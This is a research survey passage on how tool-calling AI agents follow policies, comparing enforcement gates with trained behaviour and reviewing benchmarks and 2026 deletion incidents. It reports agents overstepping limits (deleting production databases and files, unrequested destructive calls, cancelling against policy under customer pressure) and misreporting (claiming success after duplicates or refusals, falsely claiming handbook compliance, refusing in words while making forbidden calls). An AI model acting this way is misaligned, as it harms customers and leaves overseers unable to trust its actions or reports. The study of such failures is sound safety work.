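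Yin and colleagues also tested the newer Qwen3 models, which let users switch reasoning on or off. With no tools available, Qwen3-8B invented one in 4.1% of cases with reasoning off and 5.4% with it on, a difference of about four questions out of 296. These models reason much better than Qwen2.5-7B and invented tools far less often, so training a model to reason does not inevitably lead to a rate like 90.2%. They did worse on the test with an irrelevant tool, where switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 36.2% to 56.8%, though Qwen3-32B's rose only from 46.6% to 50.7%.

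Yin and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, which describes how the company tested those models, as evidence that stronger reasoning can bring more made-up statements. This is limited support for a link between reasoning and fabrication, because it concerns the content of answers rather than calls to missing tools, and those models are now old.

The trend from smaller to larger models also cannot simply be extrapolated. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with PPO and a correctness-only reward, the 7B model searched about twice as often as the 3B model, which they took as a sign that over-calling grows with size. But in Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the number of calls rose fastest in the smallest model, also 3B. The two studies used different tools and training data, and either difference could matter more than the number of parameters.

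## How rule-enforced and trained designs behave differently

A trained calling policy makes some calls more likely than others, whereas an enforcement gate, which is code between the model and the tool, blocks any call that breaks a stated condition. Published systems of the two kinds are hard to compare because they usually also differ in their models, prompts and tasks. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, kept the model and the tasks the same and varied only how the record of the task reaches the model. Their designs range from leaving the model to work out from the conversation what it may still do to having code make the final decision.

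### A step that is already finished

The agent in these tests runs a purchasing project. A brief lists the steps, such as requesting quotes and obtaining an insurance certificate, and specifies which must come before others. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and changes the plan. Under the brief, the agent must perform each step once and repeat it only if the user explicitly orders a redo. Every request has a new work-order number, and the agent books a step by writing a line with the step's code and that number. A program checks these lines, and the whole project fails if even one booking is missing, forbidden or repeated.

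In one project, the agent obtains the insurance certificate at turn 15. At turn 20, the user asks it to sort out the delivery insurance and gives a new work-order number, but doesn't ask it to redo anything. The agent should confirm that the step is done and book nothing. The table shows what Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, did without step-by-step reasoning. The last column gives its success rate over 128 ten-step projects.

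| Version | What the model receives | What it did at turn 20 | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The brief and the conversation | Booked the step again | 0.38 |
| Checklist | Also an accurate list that marks the step as done | Noted that the list marked it as done, then booked it again | 0.55 |
| Instruction | A line stating that the step is already done | Confirmed the old work order | 0.84 |
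| Enforcement gate | The same line, plus code that refuses forbidden bookings | Confirmed the old work order, so the gate had nothing to refuse | 0.98 |

To produce the instruction, a language model turns the brief into a graph of steps and matches each new message to one of them. Code then looks up whether that step is open, blocked, done or cancelled.

The 0.98 is mostly due to the gate, since a dummy program with no memory that books every request it receives scores 0.99 behind the same gate. The scoring also exaggerates the gaps between the lower scores, because it counts a refusal as a booking if the model copies the new work-order number into it. When Zhang and colleagues count such lines as refusals, the four scores become 0.50, 0.79, 0.90 and 0.98. Real tool calls avoid this problem, and a smaller test that used them on 50 projects gave 0.34, 0.62, 0.96 and 0.98. On that evidence,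 a clear instruction works nearly as well as a gate when the model obeys it.

To find out why an accurate checklist fails, the researchers replayed the turns where the user mentions a finished step, changing one thing at a time. Qwen3-235B booked the step again in 21% of replies from the transcript, 10% with the checklist and 1% with the instruction. Most of these repeat bookings came in replies that confirmed the prerequisites were met but did not mention that the step was done. When the researchers erased the agent's earlier booking from the conversation, the rate rose to 79%. The model evidently relies more on its own past actions than on a list supplied by someone else. This may be why it did better with an unchecked list that it wrote itself (0.70) than with the accurate one (0.55).

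### Where the pattern changes

Reasoning before each reply narrows the gaps. With it, Qwen3-235B scored 0.80 with the transcript, 0.80 with the checklist, 0.88 with the instruction and 0.95 with the gate. But reasoning only helps if the brief states the rule that each step happens once. With an earlier brief that omitted the rule, the transcript version scored 0.27 without reasoning and 0.29 with it. With reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the study, completed all 32 projects from the transcript alone when the brief stated the rule, and 16 when it didn't. A capable model with complete instructions may therefore need no gate for this kind of work, although 32 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of several percent.

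The results in customer service were more mixed. Zhang and colleagues had a language model translate the airline policy from τ²-bench into 16 rules covering the six tools that write to the database. They compared four versions of Qwen3-235B over 100 conversations each.

| Version | Success | Rule-breaking writes executed |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.39 | 26 |
| Relevant facts and rules shown after each lookup | 0.52 | 4 |
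| Warning, which the agent can override by repeating the call | 0.49 | 8 |
| Enforcement gate | 0.54 | 0 |

The last three success rates are too close to rank, but only the gate stopped every forbidden write. In one conversation with overridable warnings, the customer claimed that a colleague had promised a cancellation. The agent acknowledged that the booking didn't qualify but cancelled it anyway "as a goodwill gesture".

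The same gate had no measurable effect on Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller but newer model, which scored 0.73 without it and 0.755 with it. That model attempted a write that the rules could catch in only 3.5% of conversations, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Most of its wrong writes were permitted actions with the wrong flight, passenger or payment card. A gate's benefit depends on how often a model breaks rules that a program can check. Model size is a poor guide to that, since the smaller model solved almost twice as many tasks.

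Enforcement can also hurt. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, test whether an agent remembers to do something later. The agent lives through a simulated week of 80 steps with 81 scored tasks, such as taking medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. The clock and the message channels stay hidden until the agent checks them. At each step, it selects the tasks that are due from a menu that also contains decoys. The score is

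$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts due tasks that the agent selected, $FP$ selections that were not due, and $FN$ due tasks that it missed. Liu and Gabriel tried eight set-ups on eight models, including reminders, to-do lists and teams of agents, and none was best for every model.

In this test, the record alone doesn't settle whether a task is due. Software has to judge whether a scene described in ordinary prose matches the condition. Zhang and colleagues gave that job to the same model that was acting as the agent, with these results:

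| Version | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Instruction | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate that refuses tasks it judges not to be due | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate that refuses only finished or cancelled tasks | 0.72 | 0.66 |

As a judge, Qwen3.6-35B recognised only 37% of the tasks that were due. The gate that relied on it refused about 21 selections per run, including 17 correct ones. The checklist did well because it reminded the agent what each task was waiting for and let the agent judge. All the runs repeat one simulated week, so the smaller differences mean little, but the drop from 0.63 to 0.55 is hard to dismiss given so many wrong refusals.

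### Consistency

Code applies a condition in the same way every time, and one effect is to make different models perform more alike. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Tool Interface Design*, call their method State-Machine Augmented Generation. A state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves between them only on set events. The method wraps each write tool in such a machine and lets the model operate it as a tool:

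1. The model calls the tool, for example to change an order.
2. Code checks the arguments and the business rules but changes nothing. It returns either an error or a confirmation message for the customer.
3. If the customer agrees, the model calls the tool again with `explicitly_confirmed` set to true, and code makes the change.

The harness can also hide every tool except the login tools until the customer logs in. On τ-bench's retail tasks, adding the state machines raised the success rate of Llama 3.1 405B from 62.3% to 77.9% and that of GPT-4o from 71.7% to 80.3%. The two models started 19 points apart, and with the rest of the framework added, they finished within a point of each other. The dry run guarantees that the rules get checked before a change, but the model still judges whether the customer said yes, as in Rasa's system.

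A gate can refuse a wrong call, but it can't make the agent take a missing step. *PolicyGuide* tries to solve this problem by converting the operator's policy into a graph of steps. Before each reply, a second language model, the verifier, reads the conversation and follows the graph to the first step that the agent has not completed. The agent then receives guidance on that step, and code stores the current position in the graph. If the agent attempts a write call too early, code removes the call and consults the verifier again.

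With GPT-5.4, this raised pass^4 (success in all four attempts) from 0.46 to 0.62 on airline tasks and from 0.19 to 0.61 on telecom tasks, but only from 0.60 to 0.61 on retail tasks. Telecom has the longest procedures, in which the agent must diagnose a fault, instruct the customer and check the result. Many of those steps involve no write call, so a gate on write calls does not check them.

The graph and the verifier worked much better together than either did alone. On 40 telecom tasks, the unguided agent had a pass^4 of 0.25. Pasting the graph into its prompt gave 0.33, and a verifier with the prose policy but no graph gave 0.35. Combining the graph and the verifier gave 0.68, and raised the share of runs that reached the right outcome with every required step in order from 17.5% to 56.2%. The gate still doesn't strictly enforce the policy, because it stops only the first unauthorised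 write after each customer message. An agent that immediately repeats the call gets through. The verifier adds about $0.40 to each conversation. Checks written purely in code cost far less, and in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* they took less than a millisecond.

Training can make an agent more consistent too. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested one set of procedural rules both as a gate on tool calls and as part of a training reward. The gate, which blocked a bad call once with a warning, improved compliance for five of seven models, mostly the weaker ones, but two strong models got slightly worse. When the rules were part of the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter model, they raised its accuracy by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5 on kinds of procedure it had not practised. The comparison is indirect, because the trained model was not one of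 the seven and its tools only did arithmetic under names like `tool_a`.

One advantage of training is that the reward can take into account rules that require the agent to do something eventually, because the program scores the finished conversation. A gate can't enforce these rules, because the agent might still comply before the conversation ends. In the purchasing projects, omissions were the gate's main remaining error.

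### Requests that nobody planned for

If a patient booking a hospital appointment stops to ask about a symptom, a fixed flow chart needs one extra branch for the question and another to return to the booking. *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents a more flexible design. The developer writes the procedure in a mixture of plain language and pseudocode, and lists what must come before each action. For example, the agent must search for free slots before booking, and must book before telling the patient the result. Answering an unrelated question has no prerequisites, so the agent can do it at any time. Before the model acts, software called a controller gives it a list of the actions that are not yet available. If the model proposes one of these anyway, another controller rejects it and the model tries again.

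The researchers tested this with simulated users who changed their minds, skipped steps or avoided the agent's questions. The table gives the share of conversations in which GPT-4o achieved the user's main goal, using workflows from the researchers' own company.

| Agent | Cooperative users | Disruptive users |
|---|---|---|
| Best version with the procedure only in the prompt | 62.5% | 18.2% |
| FlowAgent | 67.7% | 32.0% |

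FlowAgent's success rate fell by more than half, although the decline was slight, as Shi and colleagues describe it, for the share of subtasks completed (from 85.1% to 75.2%). The prompt-only agent, which was free to improvise, coped with surprises even worse. On one public dataset with cooperative users, FlowAgent did slightly worse than a plain prompt (32.8% against 34.6%), so the extra structure doesn't always help. FlowAgent also helps less with long procedures than the method in *PolicyGuide*. *PolicyGuide* compared the two on the 40 telecom tasks, where FlowAgent reached a pass^4 of 0.35 using the same graph.

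A gate also allows any error that its designer didn't write a rule against. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-35B real tools and asked for a step whose prerequisites were missing, it sometimes performed the prerequisites without being asked and then the step. The gate allowed every call because each one followed its rules when the agent made it. A stricter gate that also refused any step the user hadn't asked for eliminated these errors.

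### Sensitivity to wording

Customers' phrasing can cause a gate to make errors. The purchasing tests used requests written from fixed templates, which the matching software read almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues then had another model rephrase the requests and compared success on 64 of the larger projects.

| Version | Template wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.41 | 0.50 |
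| Checklist | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Instruction | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Enforcement gate | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The matching software behind the gate misread only 29 of 1,216 requests, mostly by confusing "the major equipment acquisition" with a neighbouring step. But each misreading could produce a definite instruction that a step was already done, and an agent that followed the instruction then left the step out. The same model interpreted the new phrasing correctly when it worked from the transcript. Rasa's fixed flows can fail in the same way.

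Checks can also be too literal. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a language model compares each write call with a checklist. With Gemini as the model, the checker blocked a valid change because the customer had clearly agreed but hadn't used the exact word it was looking for. In another case, it required the agent to offer insurance again after the customer had declined it. The agent completed that task in all four attempts without the checker, but in only two of four with it.

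Trained behaviour, by contrast, is sensitive to the operator's phrasing. When Zhang and colleagues moved the one-line instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where operators usually put their rules, the success rate fell from 0.84 to 0.39. The success rate of the gate version, which includes the same line, fell from 0.98 to 0.66. The gate still blocked forbidden bookings, but it couldn't make the agent perform the steps the agent now skipped.

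### Auditing the agent

A reviewer can read a rule in code and find out exactly which calls it refused. A trained policy provides no such record of refused calls, and the agent's own account is a poor substitute. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must follow long company handbooks, found that nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken.

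Readable rules also expose disagreements about the policy. In *Soteria* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a τ²-bench booking to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. The airline policy leaves open whether an agent may do this. The benchmark gave full marks, but *Soteria* counts the upgrade as a violation. Its gate also requires the agent to check first that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. Zhang and colleagues, working from the same policy, removed a similar rule about flown segments because the benchmark's reference solutions contradicted it. They also found that the reference solution to this task uses the upgrade. Writing the rules as code can't settle which reading the airline intended, but it lets the airline see that it needs to choose one.

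The customer can still be misinformed about what happened. In the purchasing tests, the gate initially reported a refusal to the agent only on the next turn, after the agent had already replied. When a booking was refused, 70 of 86 replies from Qwen3.6-35B read as if it had been made. Reporting the refusal within the same turn removed the problem.

### Changing the rules

If the airline extends its 24-hour cancellation window to 48 hours, a programmer can change one number in a gate. Having a model translate the whole policy again is riskier. When Zhang and colleagues did this with the airline policy, using an earlier version of their rule format, the resulting gate blocked 10 of the 49 write calls in the benchmark's reference solutions. Their final rules blocked none. An operator who regenerates rules automatically therefore needs a set of known correct actions to test them against.

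Rules can also be reused with a different model. GPT-5.4 wrote the airline graph in *PolicyGuide*, and the same graph, unchanged, raised pass^4 from 0.48 to 0.68 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.72 to 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fine-tuning applies to only one model, so an operator who switches models has to repeat it.

Most operators avoid retraining by putting their policy in the prompt, but this can make the prompt very long. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, estimate that such policies run from about 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, while a typical user's message has 50 to 200. They removed the policy from the prompt by training it into a model's weights in three stages: further pretraining on the policy text, imitation of worked examples, and reinforcement learning. On their tests, which involve questions about images, this improved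 accuracy by up to 79 percentage points over the same small model with the policy in its prompt. They also report that their method handles later changes to the policy better than simpler training does. Even so, replacing a paragraph in a prompt is much easier than running three stages of training, so the method suits a long policy that rarely changes and applies to a great many conversations.

### When to prefer each design

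The best argument for enforcement is that it doesn't depend on the model's judgement or its resistance to pressure. In the τ²-bench tests, the gate blocked every write that broke its rules, whichever model it controlled and however the simulated customer argued. Enforcement is most valuable when a mistake is hard to reverse and the rule depends on a fact in a database, such as the ticket's class or the time of booking. In those cases, a gate can be worth having even for a model that rarely breaks the rule, because it costs almost nothing to run and one wrong cancellation may be expensive. The argument is weaker once another model has to supply the facts, as *PM-Bench* and the rephrased requests showed.

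The best argument for training is that most of a conversation can't be reduced to facts a gate can check. The agent has to understand what the customer means, choose among many tools, fill in the right details and remember steps that nobody prompts it to take. A gate can at most refuse a bad attempt at these tasks. Training suits varied requests and mistakes that are easy to correct, if the operator has good examples or a reliable way to score the results.

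A shopping assistant at Kakao, a Korean internet company, shows how much rule-enforced and trained designs can add to each other. Park, Jang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A Practical Approach for Building Production-Grade Conversational Agents with Workflow Graphs*. They began with one long prompt, then split the work into a graph whose nodes each have their own short instructions and tools, and finally fine-tuned the model on conversations that people had corrected.

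| Model and measure | One prompt | Graph | Graph and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B, right tool and arguments | 57.8% | 61.6% | 88.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, required format | 73.4% | 81.3% | 96.9% |
| Kakao's model, right tool and arguments | 74.4% | 79.0% | 89.0% |
| Kakao's model, required format | 65.5% | 95.1% | 98.7% |

For Kakao's own model, the graph accounted for most of the improvement in format. For both models, fine-tuning improved the choice of tool more than the graph did. The test conversations came from the same collection as the training data, which probably inflates the fine-tuned versions' scores.

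The Denver cancellation is similarly divided between code and a trained model. Code can check the ticket and require a valid reason and the customer's confirmation. But if the customer writes "I've been rough since Tuesday and the doctor isn't keen on me flying", a trained model has to recognise that as a health reason, and the gate will rely on whatever the model records.

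## Damage from mistaken calls

An agent can do damage even when everyone involved means well. If it misreads a request, a record or a reply from the booking system, it may write a mistaken call, which the harness executes like any other.

### Six kinds of mistake

All the calls in this table can match their schemas.

| Mistake | Airline example | Why the call looks valid |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | A customer has two Denver bookings, and the agent cancels the wrong one. | The number belongs to a real booking. |
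| Wrong or invented argument | A customer asks to fly "on Friday", and the agent guesses which Friday. | The argument is a real date. |
| Duplicate action | The call that adds a bag times out, the agent sends it again, and the airline charges for two bags. | Each call is correct by itself. |
| Condition not met | The agent cancels an uninsured basic-economy ticket. | The tool doesn't check the business rules. |
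| Irreversible action without confirmation | A customer mentions having flu and asks about the options, and the agent cancels the flight. | The call is the same with or without a yes. |
| Too much personal data | To look up a flight's status, the agent pastes the customer's whole record, passport number included, into a web search. | The search field accepts any text. |

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes wrong arguments in tool calls as the most common error agents make when carrying out a reasonable plan. It also describes how an agent can lose an instruction it had been following, such as "confirm before acting". When a conversation grows too long for the model's context, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which may leave out the instruction.

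In the last row, a read call causes damage by sending the passport number to another company. Benchmarks that check for damage in the final state of a database can't detect this.

ToolEmu (2024) was an early attempt to measure harmful mistakes. It used a language model to simulate the tools, so researchers could put agents in risky situations without building the software. ToolEmu reported that even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases, and 68.8% of the failures it identified were judged realistic. Those agents are now obsolete, and because the tests concentrated on risky situations, the 23.9% figure does not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

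### CAREFUL-Bench

Newer tests run real code and record what each call changes. *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) revisits the multi-turn conversations of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The leaderboard's checker doesn't penalise extra calls if the simulated services end up in the right state, so a model can delete a file, recreate it and still get full marks.

The study ran each of the leaderboard's 128 functions in the simulators, compared the state before and after, and found that 49 functions changed it. Two people and two language models then judged which of the 49 were destructive, meaning that they delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act on the physical world. A function counted as destructive if at least one of the four judged it so, which gave 24. A program then replayed each model's logged calls and counted the destructive ones that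 the reference solution doesn't contain, along with repeated writes.

The table covers the 200 conversations in the leaderboard's basic multi-turn category. Under the stricter score, a conversation also fails if it includes an unrequested destructive call or a duplicate write.

| Model | Official score | Stricter score | Unrequested destructive calls | Duplicate writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 62.5% | 48 | 0 |
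| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 69.0% | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 24 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 46.5% | 30 | 0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 6.5% | 5.5% | 137 | 71 |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small open model trained for tool use, passed 154 conversations under the official rules, but 29 of those contained a destructive call that nobody had asked for. Excluding passes with such calls reduces its total to 125 and Sonnet's from 143 to 138, which puts Sonnet ahead. Kovalenko and Redchych had a $100 budget for commercial models and did not test the larger Claude models.

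Unrequested destructive calls were especially common when the function the model needed was missing. In the 200 conversations designed to test this, Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 such calls, often by using a destructive function in place of the missing one. Similarly, if the airline's agent had no tool for changing a flight, it might cancel the booking and buy a new one at today's fare.

The counts depend on what qualifies as destructive. Over all 800 conversations, Haiku made 201 unrequested destructive calls by the final definition but 70 by one annotator's narrower one. The counts differ largely because the final definition includes overwriting a file. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

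Kovalenko and Redchych also tested whether models ask permission. The leaderboard's standard simulated user never replies to questions, so they added a scripted user who does. Of the 800 conversations, 712 require at least one destructive call. No model completed more than 6 of these with the user's approval before every destructive call. Haiku had approval for 53 of its 1,402 destructive calls. It mostly asked what the user meant rather than for permission, and its average score rose by 4.4 points when it got answers.

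Acting without confirmation isn't necessarily careless, since the simulated users state exactly what they want and nobody told the models to confirm. A person who says "delete that file" may be annoyed by "Are you sure?" But the result shows that an operator can't expect these models to ask for confirmation by default. An airline that requires confirmation has to tell the model to ask for it or enforce the requirement some other way.

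Labelling destructive functions in the tool descriptions, using the Model Context Protocol's format, didn't help either. None of the eight models measurably changed its behaviour. The researchers didn't tell the models to use the labels, so it is unclear whether a model would respect them if told to.

### Duplicates after an unclear reply

Careful models rarely repeat a write for no reason. Duplicate writes are a bigger problem when the connection fails. Suppose an agent calls an airline's tool to add a bag, and the request times out. The airline may never have received the request, it may have added the bag but the reply was lost, or it may still be processing the request. The agent should retry only in the first case, but it gets the same timeout in all three.

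Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on this problem in six simulated services, including billing, email and a ticket system. The software inserted faults on purpose and kept a complete record of what each service did. Each task ended with an instruction that every action should happen exactly once. The table shows how often models carried out an action twice, for six frontier models and two weaker ones. (Li reports the ninth, GPT-4.1, separately because it completed only part of the tests.)

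| What the service did | What the agent received | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Acted, then reported an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| Acted 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| Received the request twice and acted twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

After a timeout, the frontier models nearly always checked whether the action had gone through before trying again. This works when only the reply is missing. If the request is still on its way, the agent finds nothing, sends another, and both arrive. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, still duplicated the action in 25% of these cases.

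Li proves that checking can't solve this problem unless the agent knows how long a request can take. Suppose a request times out at time $t_0$, and compare two possible worlds:

1. In the first world, the service never carries out the request. An agent that always finishes the task within time $T$ must therefore send it again by $t_0 + T$.
2. In the second world, the service carries out the original request at $t_0 + \delta$. The change takes up to $\lambda$ longer to appear when the agent looks.
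3. If $\delta > T + \lambda$, the agent has seen exactly the same things in both worlds when it decides to resend. So it resends in the second world too, and the action happens twice.

Waiting helps if the delay is short and known. When every late request took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking achieved exactly-once results in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a harness designed for delays of up to an hour did so in only 84%, and its runs took about 50 simulated minutes on average, too long for a customer waiting to find out about a bag.

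An idempotency key is a better solution. The agent attaches a unique label to the request, and the service acts on each label only once, however many copies arrive. When Li made keys available on every write, the models attached one in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents that retried a late request with its original key produced no duplicates in 432 attempts. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the second.

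Frontier models duplicated fewer actions when they had no way to check (13%) than when they could look the action up (28% to 31%), because without a lookup they usually asked a human operator. Automatic retries by the harness, a common default in software, cut the share of runs in which the action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. An airline's own networking code could therefore introduce duplicates even with a careful model.

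In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Some of these reports are hard to blame on the model. When the network delivers a request twice, the customer pays for two bags, but the agent receives an ordinary success message and has no reason to investigate.

These percentages apply only after a fault of the given type. How often an airline's agent would charge someone twice also depends on how often its booking system times out. Runs without a fault produced no duplicates.

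### PocketOS

The best-known incident of 2026 was the deletion on 24 April of a database belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. News reports got some details wrong. For instance, 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* describes the code editor Cursor as a product of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The founder's statement is a better starting point, although it came from an angry customer who did not yet know whether the data would be recovered.

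According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Cursor's agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 and working on a routine task in staging, a testing environment, when it ran into credentials that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for an access token, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent a single deletion request to Railway. The volume held the live production database that customers depended on, and the database was gone in nine seconds.

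The model should have reported the mismatch and stopped. Instead, it used a token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains, and it didn't check what the volume contained. Crane adds that the project's rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The potential loss was so large that even a slight doubt would have justified asking the user first.

But the token should not have allowed the deletion. It gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, with no confirmation and no way to undo it. If the token had covered only domains, the same call would have failed with an error message.

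Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume and restored a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps backups elsewhere and that the deletion only made them look unavailable. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, as Crane confirmed in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware (2026). In the meantime, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

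Afterwards, Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken every rule it was given. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, much weaker than the deletion request itself, although Crane treats it as a confession. A model asked to explain a disaster writes an explanation that fits the conversation, whether or not it describes what led to the call.

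Nobody had asked for the deletion. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also without being asked, according to an account the independent evaluator METR gave the following month.

### A live database in the wrong slot

The July deletion began with a single wrong argument. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the accident to 28 July. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), gives a fuller account based on the developer's Reddit post.

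The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command can use a "shadow" database as scratch space, which it empties before rebuilding. The agent gave it the address of the live database as the shadow database. This reset all 22 tables, and the site lost its user records, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The agent then stopped and told the developer what it had done. Most of the content could be recovered or rebuilt from backups and other copies.

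The model chose the address, and the permissions the developer had deliberately granted it allowed everything else. A rule against destructive commands might not have prevented the accident, because a command called `diff` sounds as if it only reads data. The agent would have had to know that a shadow database gets reset, or the live database would have had to reject the reset.

### 48,218 files

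In September, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* notes that the developer has since removed the post, so this is the least certain of the three cases.

*Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, from the French site Developpez.com, attributes the loss to a cleanup script that the agent wrote. The script reportedly failed to recognise certain links in Windows, which SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* identifies as junctions. A junction makes a folder stored in one place appear in another, so a script that empties a temporary folder can follow a junction out of it and delete the original files.

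On this account, the agent was only trying to tidy up, but its script contained a bug that a human programmer could also have written. The agent's permissions determined how much damage the bug could do. The script could delete files throughout the project, and it also damaged the local data of Git, which records earlier versions of the code and which a developer would normally use to undo such a mistake.

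### From coding agents to customer service

All three were coding agents, which can run almost any command and use any passwords or tokens they find on the machine. An airline's agent normally has a short list of tools and can't search a disk for credentials or run scripts, so it could hardly repeat what happened at PocketOS or do damage with a faulty cleanup script.

Some of the causes do apply to airline bookings. `cancel_reservation` cancels any booking it receives, much as Railway's interface deleted any volume the token could reach, so one wrong number could cancel a stranger's flight. An agent could also make the equivalent of the July mistake wherever an airline uses the same tools for test bookings and real ones. A tool can also have effects that its name doesn't suggest. An agent might call a tool named `check_upgrade` to find out a price, without knowing that it also holds a seat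 and releases the old one.

A customer-service agent would probably cause a different kind of damage than a coding agent. A coding agent can destroy a company's data in one call, and people notice within minutes. A customer-service agent usually harms one customer at a time, but it may repeat the same mistake in thousands of conversations. If an airline's agent tells each customer that all went well, the airline may not find out until people arrive at the airport.

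Incident reports cover some failures and no successes, so they can't show how often such damage happens. The three deletions could have come from a hundred thousand coding sessions or a hundred million, a thousandfold difference in risk per session. All three agents ran on Claude models, but this doesn't show that those models are more dangerous than others, because the reports don't include how much people use each one.

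Public reports also overrepresent large errors. People post about a lost database, particularly if the agent's apology is colourful, but they rarely publicise a second bag fee of $40, and many customers won't notice it. An airline could estimate its own rate of mistaken calls by comparing the calls in its logs with what customers asked for, including in conversations that drew no complaints.

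## Harmful requests and instructions planted in tool results

An agent can also do damage because someone wants it to. A user may ask for a harmful action, or gradually persuade the agent to take one. Someone who never speaks to the agent may plant instructions in a web page, an email or a database entry that the agent will later read.

### Refusing in words and in calls

Developers have long trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests in text. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether agents that refuse in text also refrain from carrying out the request with tools. They gave six models simulated jobs in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each field, the agent had four or five tools, some of which opened confidential records. Seven scenarios per field included requests for records that the agent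 should not access, sometimes with a false claim of authority or urgency. Two more included requests for permitted data.

Each scenario ran under three system prompts. A neutral prompt gave no safety guidance, a cautious one told the model to check that a request was authorised before calling any tool, and an eager one urged it to call tools proactively. With other variations and three repeats, this produced 17,420 usable data points. A program scored words and calls separately:

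- **Calls** were safe if the agent attempted no forbidden call. An attempt counted even if a gate blocked it.
- **Words** were safe if the agent's final message contained a refusal and none of the personal data that the researchers had planted in the records.

The researchers call a run with safe words and unsafe tool calls a GAP. In one such run, a model that was asked for patient data replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, yet it had called the clinical database and the export tool with forbidden arguments. The table covers only the scenarios with requests for forbidden records.

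| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | Cautious prompt | Eager prompt | GAP, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 4% |

Even with the cautious prompt, agents refused in words but made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the total for that prompt. Based on the rates in the table, roughly 1,600 runs under this prompt contained a forbidden call, so the GAP cases are about one in seven of them. Usually, an agent that made a forbidden call either didn't refuse in words or refused and leaked the data anyway.

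The prompt's wording mattered far more, changing the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for Claude and 57 for GPT-5.2, with the other models in between. An operator who tested GPT-5.2 with a cautious prompt and then deployed it with an eager one would badly misjudge the risk. DeepSeek was the exception, because the eager prompt made it call fewer tools of every kind. Cartagena and Teixeira couldn't establish why.

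A verbal refusal was the least reliable sign that a model would not attempt a forbidden call when the model was GPT-5.2 under the eager prompt. It attempted one in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused in words (79%). Under the same prompt, Claude did so in 7% of the runs where it refused.

### How far to trust the 219 cases

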